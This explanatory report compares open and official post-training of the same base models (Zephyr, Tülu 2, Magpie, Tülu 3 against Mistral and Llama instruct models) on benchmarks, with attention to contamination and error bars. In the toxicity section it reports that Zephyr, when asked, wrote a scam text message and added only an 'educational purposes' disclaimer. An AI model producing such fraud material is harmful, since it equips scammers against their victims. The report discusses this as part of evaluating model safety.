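# Open and Proprietary Post-Training Compared on the Same Base Model

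## What a comparison on the same base model controls

Developers build a large language model in two steps. In pretraining, the model first learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) across a very large body of text. The resulting base model continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant. For example, it may follow a question with more questions, because questions often come in lists. The second step, post-training, is all the training that turns a base model into a usable assistant, agent or reasoner.

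Some developers publish a base model alongside their own post-trained version (the official version). The Chinese company Zhipu AI did this with its GLM-4.5 series, according to its model card, *GLM 4.5 Air*. Anyone with enough hardware can then post-train the same base differently and test the two finished models side by side, in a same-base comparison. In the best-known case, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI post-trained Meta's Llama 3.1 base models to make Tülu 3, which competes with Meta's own Llama 3.1 Instruct.

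Using the same base model matters because pretraining has a large effect on the final scores. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) post-trained several base models on the same examples. Llama 3.1 8B then scored 31.5 on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, while Qwen 2.5 7B, a slightly smaller base model from Alibaba, scored 49.4. A reader who compared only the finished models could easily attribute the 18-point gap to better post-training, even though the post-training data was identical.

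### How SFT, DPO and RLVR work

The recipes that follow rely mainly on three methods. The prompt "Explain in exactly two sentences why ice floats on water" can illustrate all three.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the training item is the prompt plus a finished answer, here two correct sentences about density. Training raises the probability that the model gives to each token of the answer. The prompt's tokens usually don't count towards training. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an Amazon recipe for GLM-4.5-Air-Base, masked out user turns, system messages and tool outputs, and 27.0 billion of its 44.5 billion tokens still counted. The answers can come from people or from a teacher model, which is a stronger or earlier model whose outputs serve as training data.

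Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs two answers to the same prompt. Suppose one has two clean sentences and the other rambles on for five, and a judge (a person or another model) prefers the first. DPO then maximises this quantity, averaged over all such pairs:

log σ( β · log[π(preferred) / π_ref(preferred)] − β · log[π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)] )

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and π_ref is the probability from a frozen copy of the model from before DPO. The constant β scales both terms, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. At the start the two models are the same, so both ratios equal 1 and σ gives 0.5. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, then with β at 0.1 the expression inside σ rises from 0 to about 0.14, and σ gives about 0.53.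 DPO doesn't need the separate reward model that older methods trained on the pairs and then optimised against. Lambert and colleagues used a variant that also adjusts for the length of each answer.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs no answer in the training item, only the prompt and a program that checks responses. For the ice prompt, the program could count sentences. The model writes its own answers, answers that pass the check receive a fixed reward, and training makes the rewarded answers more probable. Counting sentences doesn't check whether the physics is right, so RLVR suits tasks where the check covers what matters, such as a mathematics problem with a known final answer. Lambert and colleagues introduced the method under this name and ran it last, after SFT and DPO.

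### Open weights are less than an open recipe

A model has open weights if anyone can download its parameters. People can then run the model or train it further, but they learn little about how the developer made it. A post-training recipe is fully open if its developers publish the data, code, settings and resulting weights. The OSAI Index, a European index of openness in AI, has separate criteria for the weights of the base model, the weights of the model that people use, the data behind that model and the training code.

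Lambert and colleagues released the checkpoints after each training stage, the datasets for all three methods, the training and evaluation code, and the tool they used to search their data for test questions. They note that on 20 November 2024, no developer of a top-50 model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, had released that model's post-training data. "Fully open" here describes only the post-training. The pretraining data can stay private, and whatever it contained affects both sides of the comparison.

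### What stays fixed and what varies

For one base model and one test, the comparison is a subtraction:

difference = score(base, open recipe, test) − score(base, official recipe, test)

A positive number means that the open version is ahead. Since the same base stands in both terms, the subtraction fixes the architecture, the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens), the pretraining data and the pretraining compute. Everything that happened afterwards can differ:

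- Post-training data, in kind and quantity. Tülu 3 used about 939,000 prompts for SFT, Rufus-Air about 9 million samples.
- Compute. SFT of the 8B Tülu 3 model took 32 GPUs for six hours, while Chang and colleagues used 512 GPUs for theirs.
- Human annotation. For the official GLM-4.5 models, as the GLM-4.5 Team (2025), in *GLM-4.5*, reports, annotators compared responses and labelled the better one. Chang and colleagues commissioned no new human annotation.
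- Teacher models. Lambert and colleagues took many answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Zhipu AI first trained specialist versions of its own model and then distilled them into one. The public datasets behind Rufus-Air contain outputs from DeepSeek-R1, several Qwen models and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, among others.
- Release date. A team that starts a year after the official release can use datasets, teachers and published methods that the developer did not have.
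- Target benchmarks. Lambert and colleagues generated nearly 30,000 training examples for the 25 constraint types of IFEval, a test of instructions that a program can check. A gain on IFEval is then partly a result of having aimed at it.
- The evaluation harness, meaning the software, prompts and scoring rules of the test.

Teams can remove the last of these differences by running both models themselves. If they instead copy the official score from the developer's report, the gap between the two scores also includes the effect of using different harnesses, which can be large. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) varied the test conditions for nine small reasoning models. Changing the sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is, shifted accuracy by up to 15 percentage points. Running the same model on different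 computing clusters shifted one result by 8 points.

Even a shared evaluation harness may suit one model better than another. Lambert and colleagues trace many of their lowest scores to models that repeated themselves or didn't follow the answer format of the worked examples in the prompt. Such a model may be able to solve a problem and still score badly on it. Whether these failures should count against the model depends on what the reader wants to know.

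The difference in scores therefore reflects everything that differs between the two recipes. If the open version leads by five points, the cause could be better data, a newer teacher, more compute, closer attention to the benchmark or several of these together, and some other ingredient may have lowered the score. To measure the effect of one ingredient, someone has to retrain the model with only that ingredient changed, which is called an ablation. Lambert and colleagues did this for SFT on the 8B model. Without their synthetic data for specific skills, IFEval fell from 72.8 to 53.6. Without the mathematics data, GSM8K (grade-school word problems) fell from 76.2 to 64.1. Removing real user conversations lowered the score on open-ended chat but raised the safety score from 93.1 to 95.2.

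Outsiders can ablate the components of an open recipe one at a time, but for a private recipe they have only the finished official model. They therefore cannot tell from the ablations which parts of the private recipe the open one improved on and which it did worse.

### Whether both sides started from the same checkpoint

The subtraction also assumes that the developer started post-training from the exact checkpoint (saved state of the model) published as the base. Outsiders often cannot verify this.

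A comparison of post-training depends on which checkpoint the outsider starts from. The GLM-4.5 Team describes a mid-training phase between pretraining and post-training that uses instruction data, synthetic reasoning data for mathematics, science and coding, and many synthetic agent trajectories (records of a model using tools step by step). An outsider who starts from a checkpoint saved after this phase inherits all of it. If they start from an earlier checkpoint, the difference between their model and the developer's includes the effect of mid-training, which would be wrongly counted as part of post-training.

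Sometimes a model has two public checkpoints that could each be considered "the base". *Coopshift* (2026), a study of how post-training affects cooperation between models, had to choose between two for InternLM2-7B, a Chinese open-weight model. InternLM2's developers trained the SFT version from InternLM2-Base, while internlm2-7b had received additional pretraining. An open recipe applied to internlm2-7b would start with an advantage unrelated to the recipe.

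The record for Mistral 7B, from the French company Mistral AI, is even less clear. Mistral AI's *Mistral 7B* (2023) dates version 0.2 to 11 December 2023. On 24 December, ehartford (2023), in *mistralai/Mistral-7B-v0.2 (base model)*, asked the company for the base of the new instruct model. A community copy of that base dates from 23 March 2024, according to the vendor listing *Mistral-7B-v0.2* (2024). Users in the forum thread *Was this model based of Mistral-7B-v0.2 from the start?* noticed that the model card had changed the named base from v0.1 to v0.2 although the weights had not changed. One of them guessed that the company had copied old text. The card on Microsoft's Azure platform, Mistral AI's *mistralai-Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0-2*, names both versions as the base within a few lines. Version 0.2 has a context window of 32,000 tokens, against 8,000 for v0.1, and a different attention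 setting, so a comparison between an open recipe on v0.1 and the official v0.2 instruct model may not be a same-base comparison.

A "base" model may also have seen instruction data before post-training begins. In another thread, *Are Qwen models pretrained or continuously pretrained?*, users report that Qwen base models respond to a bare phrase with exam-style questions and assistant dialogue, and they infer that Alibaba included instruction data in pretraining. The developer has not confirmed this. If they are right, the comparison is still valid because both post-trained models share the same base, but the open recipe deserves less credit for its model's absolute performance.

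Researchers can check some of this from the weights. Most similarity measures show only that two checkpoints are related. *Witness Overlap* (2026) proposes a test to distinguish a parent and its child from two siblings with a common ancestor by comparing the directions in which weights changed. For a same-base comparison, researchers need to know whether the official version was trained from the published base or only shares an ancestor with it.

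### Test questions in the training data

Contamination means that a model's training data included test questions or close copies of them, which raises its score without improving its skill. Contamination from pretraining is the milder problem in this comparison because both models inherit it from the base, though their post-training may bring out memorised answers to different degrees. Contamination from post-training data can give only one of the models an advantage.

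When training data is open, researchers can search it for test questions. Lambert and colleagues looked for runs of eight consecutive tokens shared by a training prompt and a test question, and flagged the question if matches with a single training example covered more than half of its tokens. They considered a dataset contaminated if it overlapped in this way with more than 2% of the questions in any of their tests. Cleaning removed 11.3% of the examples in NuminaMath-TIR, a mathematics dataset. Scores dropped slightly after the cleaning rounds.

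Chang and colleagues combined word matching with a search for similar meaning and manual review, and removed 4,187 samples from their SFT data. The confirmed cases included verbatim or lightly reformatted problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. The researchers add that such filters cannot rule out all leakage. An eight-word match, for example, can miss a good paraphrase in a new format.

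Nobody outside the developer can search private post-training data for leaked benchmark questions. The developer may have cleaned the data more thoroughly than any open team, or hardly at all. Open recipes tend to look worse in one respect, because critics can find any leaked question in them. They can also score lower by comparison if the open team deletes contaminated examples and the developer keeps its own. The size of that effect is unknown for any official version whose data stays private.

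### How large a difference chance can produce

A benchmark is a sample of questions, and another sample would have given another score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard treatment. If a model answers a share p of n independent questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

and the standard error of the difference between two independent scores is

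SE(difference) = √( SE_A² + SE_B² )

The true value lies within about two standard errors of the measured one in 95% of cases. For two models that each get about half the questions right, the formulas give:

| Benchmark | Questions | Value of one question | SE of one score | SE of a difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, one year | 30 | 3.3 points | 9.1 points | 12.9 points |
| HumanEval (Python coding) | 164 | 0.6 points | 3.9 points | 5.5 points |
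| MATH, full test set | 5,000 | 0.02 points | 0.7 points | 1.0 point |

AIME is the extreme case and one of the most quoted. *MARO* (2026), a paper on training models through social games, describes the competition as two sets of 15 problems a year, so solving one more problem across both sets raises the score by 1/30, or 3.3 percentage points.

On AIME 2025, Chang and colleagues measured 88.3 for Rufus-Air and 84.2 for the official GLM-4.5-Air, with standard errors of 5.9 and 6.7 points respectively. The 4.1-point difference between them has a standard error of 8.9 points, more than twice its size.

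This calculation somewhat overstates the standard error. Both models answered the same 30 problems and probably found many of the same ones hard, so some of the chance variation cancels. Miller therefore recommends comparing the models question by question. If their scores on individual questions have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error falls to about 6.3 points, so a lead of 4.1 points is still weak evidence. Averaging several attempts at each problem lowers the standard error further.

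Repeated runs matter more than many published tables suggest. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran each of their nine models 20 times with different random seeds (the numbers that start the random sampling) and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, with the largest on the smallest tests. They recommend at least ten runs. Five may not be enough, because the *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025), on a Microsoft model, reports that two averages of five runs can differ by 5 to 10 points on AIME 2025. Published error bars can also mislead. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small.

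Training results also vary by chance, and none of these formulas covers that variation because they take the two finished models as given. Lambert and colleagues repeated SFT of their 70B model with three random seeds and kept the best run. The average scores across their tests were 70.0, 71.8 and 72.6. A team can gain a point or two by training with more seeds and keeping the best run, without changing its recipe.

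## Zephyr, Tülu 2 and Magpie against official chat models, 2023 to 2024

Lambert and colleagues describe the open recipes before Tülu 3 as strong in chat evaluations but behind on core skills, citing MATH, IFEval and GSM8K. Their examples are Zephyr and Tülu 2, both from late 2023. Each started from a base model whose developer had also released a chat version, so the Zephyr and Tülu 2 papers contain much of the evidence for or against the claim.

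The chat ratings in those papers come from GPT-4, an OpenAI model. In MT-Bench, a model answers 80 questions and a follow-up to each, and GPT-4 grades every answer from 1 to 10. In AlpacaEval, a model answers 805 prompts, and its score, the win rate, is the share of its answers that GPT-4 prefers to those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) warns that GPT-4 favours models that learned from its outputs, and long answers that may be wrong. Zephyr and Tülu 2 both learned from GPT-4, so their chat scores may be somewhat too high.

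### Zephyr and Mistral 7B Instruct

A team at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, made Zephyr-7B-beta from Mistral 7B without any human annotation. The official chat model at the time was Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1. The base of version 0.2 is uncertain, but that doesn't affect this comparison because version 0.2 came out about two months later.

Zephyr's SFT data came from UltraChat, a set of 1.47 million dialogues written by GPT-3.5-Turbo. A model trained on the whole set capitalised words wrongly and opened answers with phrases such as "I don't have personal experiences", even when someone asked how to clean a car. Tunstall and colleagues corrected the capitalisation, filtered out unhelpful answers and kept about 200,000 dialogues.

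Zephyr's DPO stage used UltraFeedback, which has 64,000 prompts, four answers to each from different models, and GPT-4's ratings of those answers. The highest-rated answer became the preferred one, and the rejected one was chosen at random from the other three, because always using the worst would have made the pairs less varied and too easy to tell apart. The final model was trained for one epoch on the SFT data and three on the preference pairs. A typical training run took two to four hours on 16 GPUs.

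Two of the scores below, GSM8K and ToxiGen, come from *Camels in a Changing Climate* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which tested Zephyr but not Mistral AI's model. ToxiGen counts toxic answers to prompts designed to elicit them, so a lower score is better. Neither paper used IFEval.

| Test | Zephyr-7B-beta | Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (1 to 10) | 7.34 | 6.84 |
| AlpacaEval, win rate | 90.6% | no score |
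| MMLU (general knowledge) | 61.4 | 55.4 |
| GSM8K | 28.0 | no score |
| ToxiGen, toxic answers | 64.0% | no score |

Zephyr also led by 7.5 points on ARC (school science questions) and by 8.9 on HellaSwag (common sense). Its small lead on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, should be set aside because Ivison and colleagues found prompts from that test in UltraFeedback. They left the test out of comparisons involving models trained on UltraFeedback.

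Preference training accounts for the MT-Bench lead. After one pass of SFT, the model scored 6.64, slightly below the official model's 6.84. One pass of DPO raised the score to 7.00, and further training raised it to 7.34. DPO on the base model without SFT gave only 4.76, because the model struggled to learn the format of a conversation and filled its answers with stray turn markers.

Mistral AI's model probably had no comparable stage. Ivison and colleagues, who count DPO as reinforcement learning, list it among the models trained without reinforcement learning. Zephyr therefore beat a model with fairly light official post-training, and its result is weak evidence about how an open recipe would do against a model whose developer had invested heavily in this stage.

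Another weakness is that the official model's score of 6.84 probably came from a public leaderboard, since Tunstall and colleagues mark the scores they measured themselves and this one is unmarked. The same model can score differently in different papers. When Ivison and colleagues ran AlpacaEval on Zephyr, they got 86.3% instead of 90.6%, a difference of about four times the published standard error. Part of the difference may be because they used one version of GPT-4 as the judge in all their tests, while AlpacaEval did not fix the version.

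Answer length also complicates the comparison. In the same tests, Zephyr's answers were nearly twice as long as those of the 7B Tülu 2 model, but Zephyr's win rate was only about one point higher.

### Tülu 2 and Llama 2 Chat

Llama 2 Chat was harder to match, because Meta had trained it with reinforcement learning on a large amount of human feedback. Ivison and colleagues, most of them at the Allen Institute for AI, post-trained the Llama 2 base models at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They released the checkpoints, data, and training and evaluation code.

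Their SFT mix held 326,154 examples. About a third were ShareGPT conversations, which ChatGPT users had shared online, and much of the rest also came from OpenAI's models. The mix also included 50,000 examples from a collection of academic language tasks, 50,000 with step-by-step reasoning, and a smaller number of human-written dialogues. The team then ran DPO with Zephyr's preference data and nearly the same settings. DPO on the 70B model took about a week on a 512-core TPU machine, and the team believed the result was the largest publicly released DPO model.

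Each cell gives the score of Tülu 2 with DPO first and that of Llama 2 Chat second:

| Test | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 6.27 / 6.27 | 7.00 / 6.65 | 7.89 / 6.86 |
| AlpacaEval, win rate | 85.1 / 87.3 | 89.5 / 91.4 | 95.1 / 94.5 |
| GSM8K | 34.5 / 12.0 | 49.5 / 9.0 | 71.5 / 59.0 |
| HumanEval (ten attempts) | 40.0 / 24.0 | 48.9 / 33.1 | 68.9 / 52.1 |
| MMLU | 50.7 / 46.8 | 55.3 / 53.2 | 67.8 / 60.9 |
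| ToxiGen, toxic answers | 0.5 / 0.0 | 1.1 / 0.0 | 0.2 / 0.0 |

These results are nearly the opposite of the later claim. Llama 2 Chat was slightly ahead on AlpacaEval at the two smaller sizes, though the 2.2-point gap at 7B could easily be due to chance, since its standard error is about 1.7 points. On GSM8K, the open version led by 12 to 40 points.

The GSM8K lead probably overstates the difference in mathematical skill. The step-by-step portion of the Tülu 2 data included the GSM8K training set, so the model had practised on problems of this type. The test format may also have hurt Meta's model. The prompt contains eight worked examples, and the scoring program takes the last number in the response as the answer. At 13B, Llama 2 Chat scored 9.0 in this format, while the base model scored 25.0. The chat model seems more likely to have handled the worked examples badly than to have lost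 that much arithmetic ability in Meta's post-training.

MT-Bench offers a rough check because its mathematics questions are asked as ordinary chat. On these questions, GPT-4 gave Tülu 2 2.35 and Llama 2 Chat 2.40 at 7B, and 2.95 and 3.45 respectively at 13B. Tülu 2 led only at 70B, with 4.65 against 3.30. Each grade averages just 20 answers, so the results can't settle the question, but they don't support a large lead for Tülu 2 at the smaller sizes.

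Another comparison in the same paper also counts against the claim. Meta built Code Llama by further pretraining Llama 2 models on code, then used a private dataset to make the Instruct version. Ivison and colleagues trained the same Code Llama bases on their open SFT mix, without DPO. At all three sizes, their version scored higher than Meta's on GSM8K and HumanEval but lower on AlpacaEval. At 34B, it scored 54.0 on GSM8K to Meta's 38.0, and its AlpacaEval win rate was 76.8% to Meta's 84.5%. The lack of DPO may explain much of the AlpacaEval gap, since DPO had added 8 to 11 points on the ordinary Llama 2 models.

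However, DPO lowered the 70B model's score on TydiQA, which tests question answering in several languages, from 53.6 to 35.8, below Llama 2 Chat's 44.4. The training data was mostly English, and the team suggests adding other languages at both stages.

### Toxic text from Zephyr, Tülu 2 and Llama 2 Chat

Ivison and colleagues tested the models on ToxiGen, using 500 hateful prompts about each of its social groups, and had a classifier label each answer as toxic or not. Tülu 2 with DPO gave toxic answers to at most 1.1% of the prompts, close to Llama 2 Chat, which gave none. Zephyr gave toxic answers to 64.0%, not far below the 77.3% of the Llama 2 7B base model.

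Zephyr and Tülu 2 used the same preference data, so the difference in their toxicity must come mainly from the base model or the SFT data. SFT data alone can have a large effect. Before any DPO, Llama 2 7B gave toxic answers 39.9% of the time when trained on the older Tülu mix and 7.0% when trained on the Tülu 2 mix. DPO then reduced the Tülu 2 model's rate to 0.5%.

Tunstall and colleagues state that they did not consider safety. In one sample conversation, a user asks for a scam text message, and Zephyr writes it, adding a note that the message is fake and for educational purposes. They suggest that adding adversarial examples to the DPO data would help. Zephyr's 64.0% on ToxiGen shows that it was unsafe by this measure, but neither team ran ToxiGen on Mistral-7B-Instruct, so the result does not show that Zephyr was less safe than the official version.

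A model that refused every prompt about a social group, including harmless ones, would also get a perfect ToxiGen score of 0.0%, because it would produce no toxic text. ToxiGen doesn't test for over-refusal or include requests for help with a crime, so the near-tie between Tülu 2 and Llama 2 Chat applies only to toxic language. Separate benchmarks such as *SORRY-Bench* (2024) later tested refusal. Ivison and colleagues left the effect of DPO on refusals to future work.

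### How Magpie takes its data from Meta's own model

Meta reported post-training its Llama 3 Instruct models on more than 10 million examples, but kept the data private. *Magpie* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) showed how to generate similar data from the finished models.

The method uses the template that chat software puts around every message. One marker opens the user's turn, and markers after the user's question close that turn and open the assistant's. Xu and colleagues sent Llama 3 Instruct only the opening marker. The model continues text, and in its training data a user's request had always followed this marker, so it wrote a plausible request. The software then put that request into the full template and sent it back, and the model answered it. The request and the answer together form one SFT example.

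The 8B Instruct model produced 3 million examples this way in 206 GPU hours, and the 70B model produced 1 million in 614. The method works even on models whose training loss excluded prompt tokens. Xu and colleagues suspect that such models still memorise what requests look like, but leave the question open.

Magpie generates new requests similar to those in Meta's private data, without recovering the originals, and its answers carry over some of the behaviour that data instilled. Anyone can download the resulting dataset, so the recipe is open in the usual sense, but its teacher is the official model or a larger one from the same family. The model trained on this dataset is therefore partly a copy of the official model it is compared with.

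Xu and colleagues trained the Llama 3 8B base with SFT alone on 300,000 filtered examples from the 8B Instruct model. They compared the two models on AlpacaEval 2, which can report a length-controlled win rate to correct for the judge's preference for long answers. The SFT model won 49.3% of the comparisons against 8B Instruct, where 50% would be a tie. Using examples from the 70B model raised this to 52.1%.

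After DPO, the fine-tuned model clearly outperformed Llama 3 8B Instruct. For each of 100,000 requests, the Instruct model wrote five answers, and a public reward model chose the best and the worst as a preference pair. When the data for both SFT and DPO came from the 70B model, the win rate against Llama 3 8B Instruct rose to 78.5%. The table below lists this version as "SFT and DPO", and its AlpacaEval 2 column uses GPT-4 Turbo as the opponent.

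| Test | Magpie, SFT only | Magpie, SFT and DPO | Llama 3 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 25.1% | 50.1% | 22.9% |
| Arena-Hard (500 difficult prompts), win rate | 18.9% | 35.7% | 20.6% |
| GSM8K | 47.9 | no score | 71.7 |
| MMLU-Redux (corrected MMLU questions) | 52.2 | no score | 58.6 |

The mathematics score shows that the student acquired only some of the teacher's abilities. The 70B teacher is strong at mathematics, but more than half of the requests it generated were for information, and few required reasoning. The student is unlikely to learn an ability that the sampled requests rarely require. Xu and colleagues generated another 150,000 examples of mathematics, code and reasoning, which raised the GSM8K score to 63.1, but they acknowledge that a gap to the official model remained.

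Magpie also applied its 70B data to three small Qwen base models and compared the results with Alibaba's own chat versions. The length-controlled win rates against those versions were 56.7%, 68.1% and 46.3%. The training data came from a different model than the chat versions, but that model was many times larger than the ones being trained.

### Three open recipes beside Llama 3.1 Instruct

Zephyr, Tülu 2 and Magpie all used DPO on a fixed set of answer pairs. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) gives an open recipe for an online version. The model writes new answers, a preference model ranks them, and the model is trained towards the preferred ones. The updated model then repeats the cycle. Few open projects can afford continuous human judgements, so the team trained its preference model on public datasets. The paper reports state-of-the-art performance from SFT and online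 training using only open data.

Lambert and colleagues later tested models trained with several of these recipes in the same evaluation harness they used for Meta's model. Their safety score averages six tests, and higher is better.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K | MATH | IFEval | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magpie 8B | 49.0 | 61.2 | 5.1 | 38.8 | 46.4 |
| RLHFlow SFT V2 | 13.6 | 81.6 | 35.7 | 52.7 | 43.5 |
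| Tülu 2 8B, SFT only | 8.9 | 60.4 | 14.0 | 42.3 | 70.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 24.2 | 83.4 | 42.5 | 80.6 | 75.2 |

For two models in the table, RLHFlow SFT V2 and this Tülu 2 model, it is unclear whether the base was Llama 3.0 or 3.1. RLHFlow SFT V2 also appears to come from Dong and colleagues' project and to predate the project's online stage, so its chat score does not indicate how well the finished recipe performs.

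It is unclear which model Magpie 8B was trained from. Xu and colleagues trained their main models from the Llama 3 8B base, but they also describe MagpieLM, which they trained from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. If the row is MagpieLM, it isn't a same-base comparison, because the open recipe was applied after the official one. The Llama 3 base seems more likely. The AlpacaEval 2 score of 49.0 is close to the 50.1 that Xu and colleagues published for their Llama 3 model, and a model trained from Llama 3.1 Instruct would have had to lose almost its entire MATH score. Even if Magpie 8B was trained from the Llama 3 base, the official model in the table is one version newer than that base.

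Magpie 8B's MATH score of 5.1 may partly reflect trouble with the format of the worked examples, which Lambert and colleagues blame for many of their lowest scores. Magpie 8B and Tülu 2 did about equally well on GSM8K, yet Tülu 2 scored nearly three times as much on MATH, which suggests that format lowered Magpie's score. Format explains the IFEval result less well, because IFEval gives an instruction without worked examples, and following the requested format is part of the skill it tests.

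Magpie's low safety score is more surprising, since its teacher was a Meta model with safety training. Xu and colleagues checked the data with Llama Guard 2, a Meta safety classifier, and found that less than 1% was potentially harmful. This may partly explain the low score, because a teacher that rarely wrote harmful requests would rarely have refused any, leaving the student few refusals to learn from.

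Magpie fits the later claim well, because it scored twice as high as the official model on chat but far lower on mathematics and instruction following. RLHFlow SFT V2 fits it only in part, because it was far behind Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on IFEval and safety but came within two points of it on GSM8K and within seven on MATH.

The Tülu 2 row explains most of the conflict with the 2023 results. Llama 3.1 8B trained on the Tülu 2 SFT mix scored 23 points below Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on GSM8K, although the same mix had put Llama 2 models ahead of Llama 2 Chat. At 70B, the model trained on the mix was about 10 points behind on GSM8K and 30 on IFEval. DPO would probably not have closed the GSM8K gap, since it changed GSM8K scores by at most 3.5 points on the Llama 2 models. The open data was the same in both years, but Meta's official version had become much stronger on these tests. The claim therefore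 holds against the official models of 2024, but the Llama 2 results are evidence against it. Lambert and colleagues used Llama 3.1 trained on the Tülu 2 data as their baseline for Tülu 3, and looked for new data on the skills where it lagged.

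## Tülu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct on tests kept out of development

While building Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues chose training data and settings by their effect on a fixed set of benchmarks, the development suite. It included MATH and IFEval, and the finished 8B model narrowly beat Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on both, by 43.7 to 42.5 and by 82.4 to 80.6. These leads are hard to interpret because a team that tries many data mixes and keeps the ones with the best MATH scores also fits the quirks of that benchmark, besides improving the model's mathematics. The team, most of it at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), therefore set aside seven other tests, the unseen suite, and didn't use them to make any decisions about the models. On these tests, Meta's models scored higher on average at both 8B and 70B.

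### How Ai2 designed the unseen suite

Most of the unseen tests cover the same skill as a test in the development suite. For example, DeepMind Mathematics is paired with MATH, and BigCodeBench with HumanEval. If a training decision raises the MATH score but not the DeepMind Mathematics score, the team has probably overfitted to MATH.

The team wrote the prompts for these tests separately from those of the development suite and tried to bring them closer to ordinary use. The prompts include the task, a request for concise reasoning and instructions for writing the final answer, but no worked examples. On the multiple-choice tests, the scoring program looks first for the exact closing sentence specified in the prompt, then for looser variants, and finally for the last capital letter standing alone. An oddly phrased correct answer is therefore more likely to get credit than it was in the development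 suite.

These prompts don't seem to put Meta's model at a disadvantage. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 48.7 on MMLU-Pro with Ai2's prompt and 49.2 with Meta's own evaluation prompt, and it scored 29.5 on GPQA with both. The harness may even suit Meta's model slightly better, because the team refined the DeepMind Mathematics prompt and scoring rules by reading the output of older models, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct but not Tülu 3. The prompt matters a great deal on that test. Replacing worked examples with instructions raised Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 20.0 to 39.4 but lowered a Llama 3.1 8B model trained on the Tülu 2 data from 21.7 to 13.6.

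### Scores on the seven tests

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tülu 3 8B | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | Tülu 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (expert-written science questions) | 28.8 | 35.7 | 43.8 | 48.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (MMLU with ten answer options) | 49.1 | 44.3 | 68.3 | 65.8 |
| AGIEval English (entrance exams and similar) | 64.2 | 59.3 | 77.8 | 75.0 |
| DeepMind Mathematics (56 types of question) | 39.3 | 35.4 | 62.4 | 49.8 |
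| BigCodeBench-Hard (148 programming tasks) | 15.5 | 7.4 | 26.4 | 21.6 |
| IFEval-OOD (constraints absent from IFEval) | 26.1 | 24.3 | 34.5 | 27.8 |
| HREF (everyday instructions), win rate | 38.5 | 32.7 | 45.6 | 42.3 |
| Average as printed | 36.4 | 34.2 | 51.3 | 47.2 |

Meta's model leads on every test except GPQA. The printed average for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct looks like a mistake, because its seven scores average 37.4. With that figure, Meta's lead at 8B is 3.2 points instead of 2.2. The other three averages match the scores in their columns.

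Lambert and colleagues conclude that Tülu 3 generalises well, since its scores are mostly comparable to those of the other models they tested. The results partly support this. Tülu 3's scores did not collapse on unfamiliar tests, and it beat Hermes 3, another open-weight post-training of the same Llama bases, on six of seven tests at each size. But calling the scores "comparable" obscures the fact that nearly all the differences between Tülu 3 and Meta's model are in the same direction.

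Some of the individual gaps could be due to chance. If Ai2 used GPQA's main set of 448 questions, the difference between the two 8B models has a standard error of about 3.1 points, so Tülu 3's 6.9-point lead is probably real. Its 4.2-point lead at 70B is only 1.3 times the standard error. On BigCodeBench-Hard, the 70B gap is seven tasks out of 148, which is less than one standard error.

### Training for IFEval's own constraints

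Tülu 3 had been trained on IFEval's 25 constraint types, so the team wrote IFEval-OOD ("out of distribution"), with 52 other constraints, to test whether the models had learned to follow constraints in general. One requires an emoji at the end of every sentence, and another requires each word to start with the next letter of the alphabet. The team attached most of the constraints to real user requests from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations, and annotators removed combinations that made no sense.

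All the models scored far lower on the held-out test than on IFEval. Tülu 3 8B fell from 82.4 to 24.3, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 80.6 to 26.1. Lambert and colleagues take this as a sign that models in general overfit to IFEval. The drop alone is weak evidence of that, though, because the held-out test also has harder instructions. For example, it asks for consecutive initial letters, which is harder than IFEval's request for lower case.

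The Tülu 3 SFT ablation is better evidence. Removing the synthetic data for specific skills lowered the 8B model's IFEval score by 19 points, but its IFEval-OOD score went from 17.6 to 18.0, so the data had not helped with new constraints. In the same experiment, removing the mathematics data lowered scores by 8.0 points on MATH and 9.0 on DeepMind Mathematics, so the gains from that data did carry over to the unseen test.

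Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's score dropped nearly as much from IFEval to IFEval-OOD, so Meta may have tuned its model for IFEval too. At 8B, the two models' IFEval-OOD scores are too close to show which is better. At 70B, Meta's model leads by 6.7 points, which is about 2.3 standard errors if the test had 500 prompts and fewer if it was smaller.

### From IFEval-OOD to IFBench

Several of the same researchers turned the idea into a public benchmark called IFBench, described in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025). It has 58 constraints, 49 of which were already in IFEval-OOD, and 300 prompts built on unreleased WildChat requests. The researchers also published 29 different constraints for training, called IFTrain, so that other teams could work on the skill without training on the test. Tülu 3 8B scored 28.9 on IFBench. The paper's tables don't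 include Llama 3.1 Instruct, so IFBench doesn't yet extend the comparison with Meta's model.

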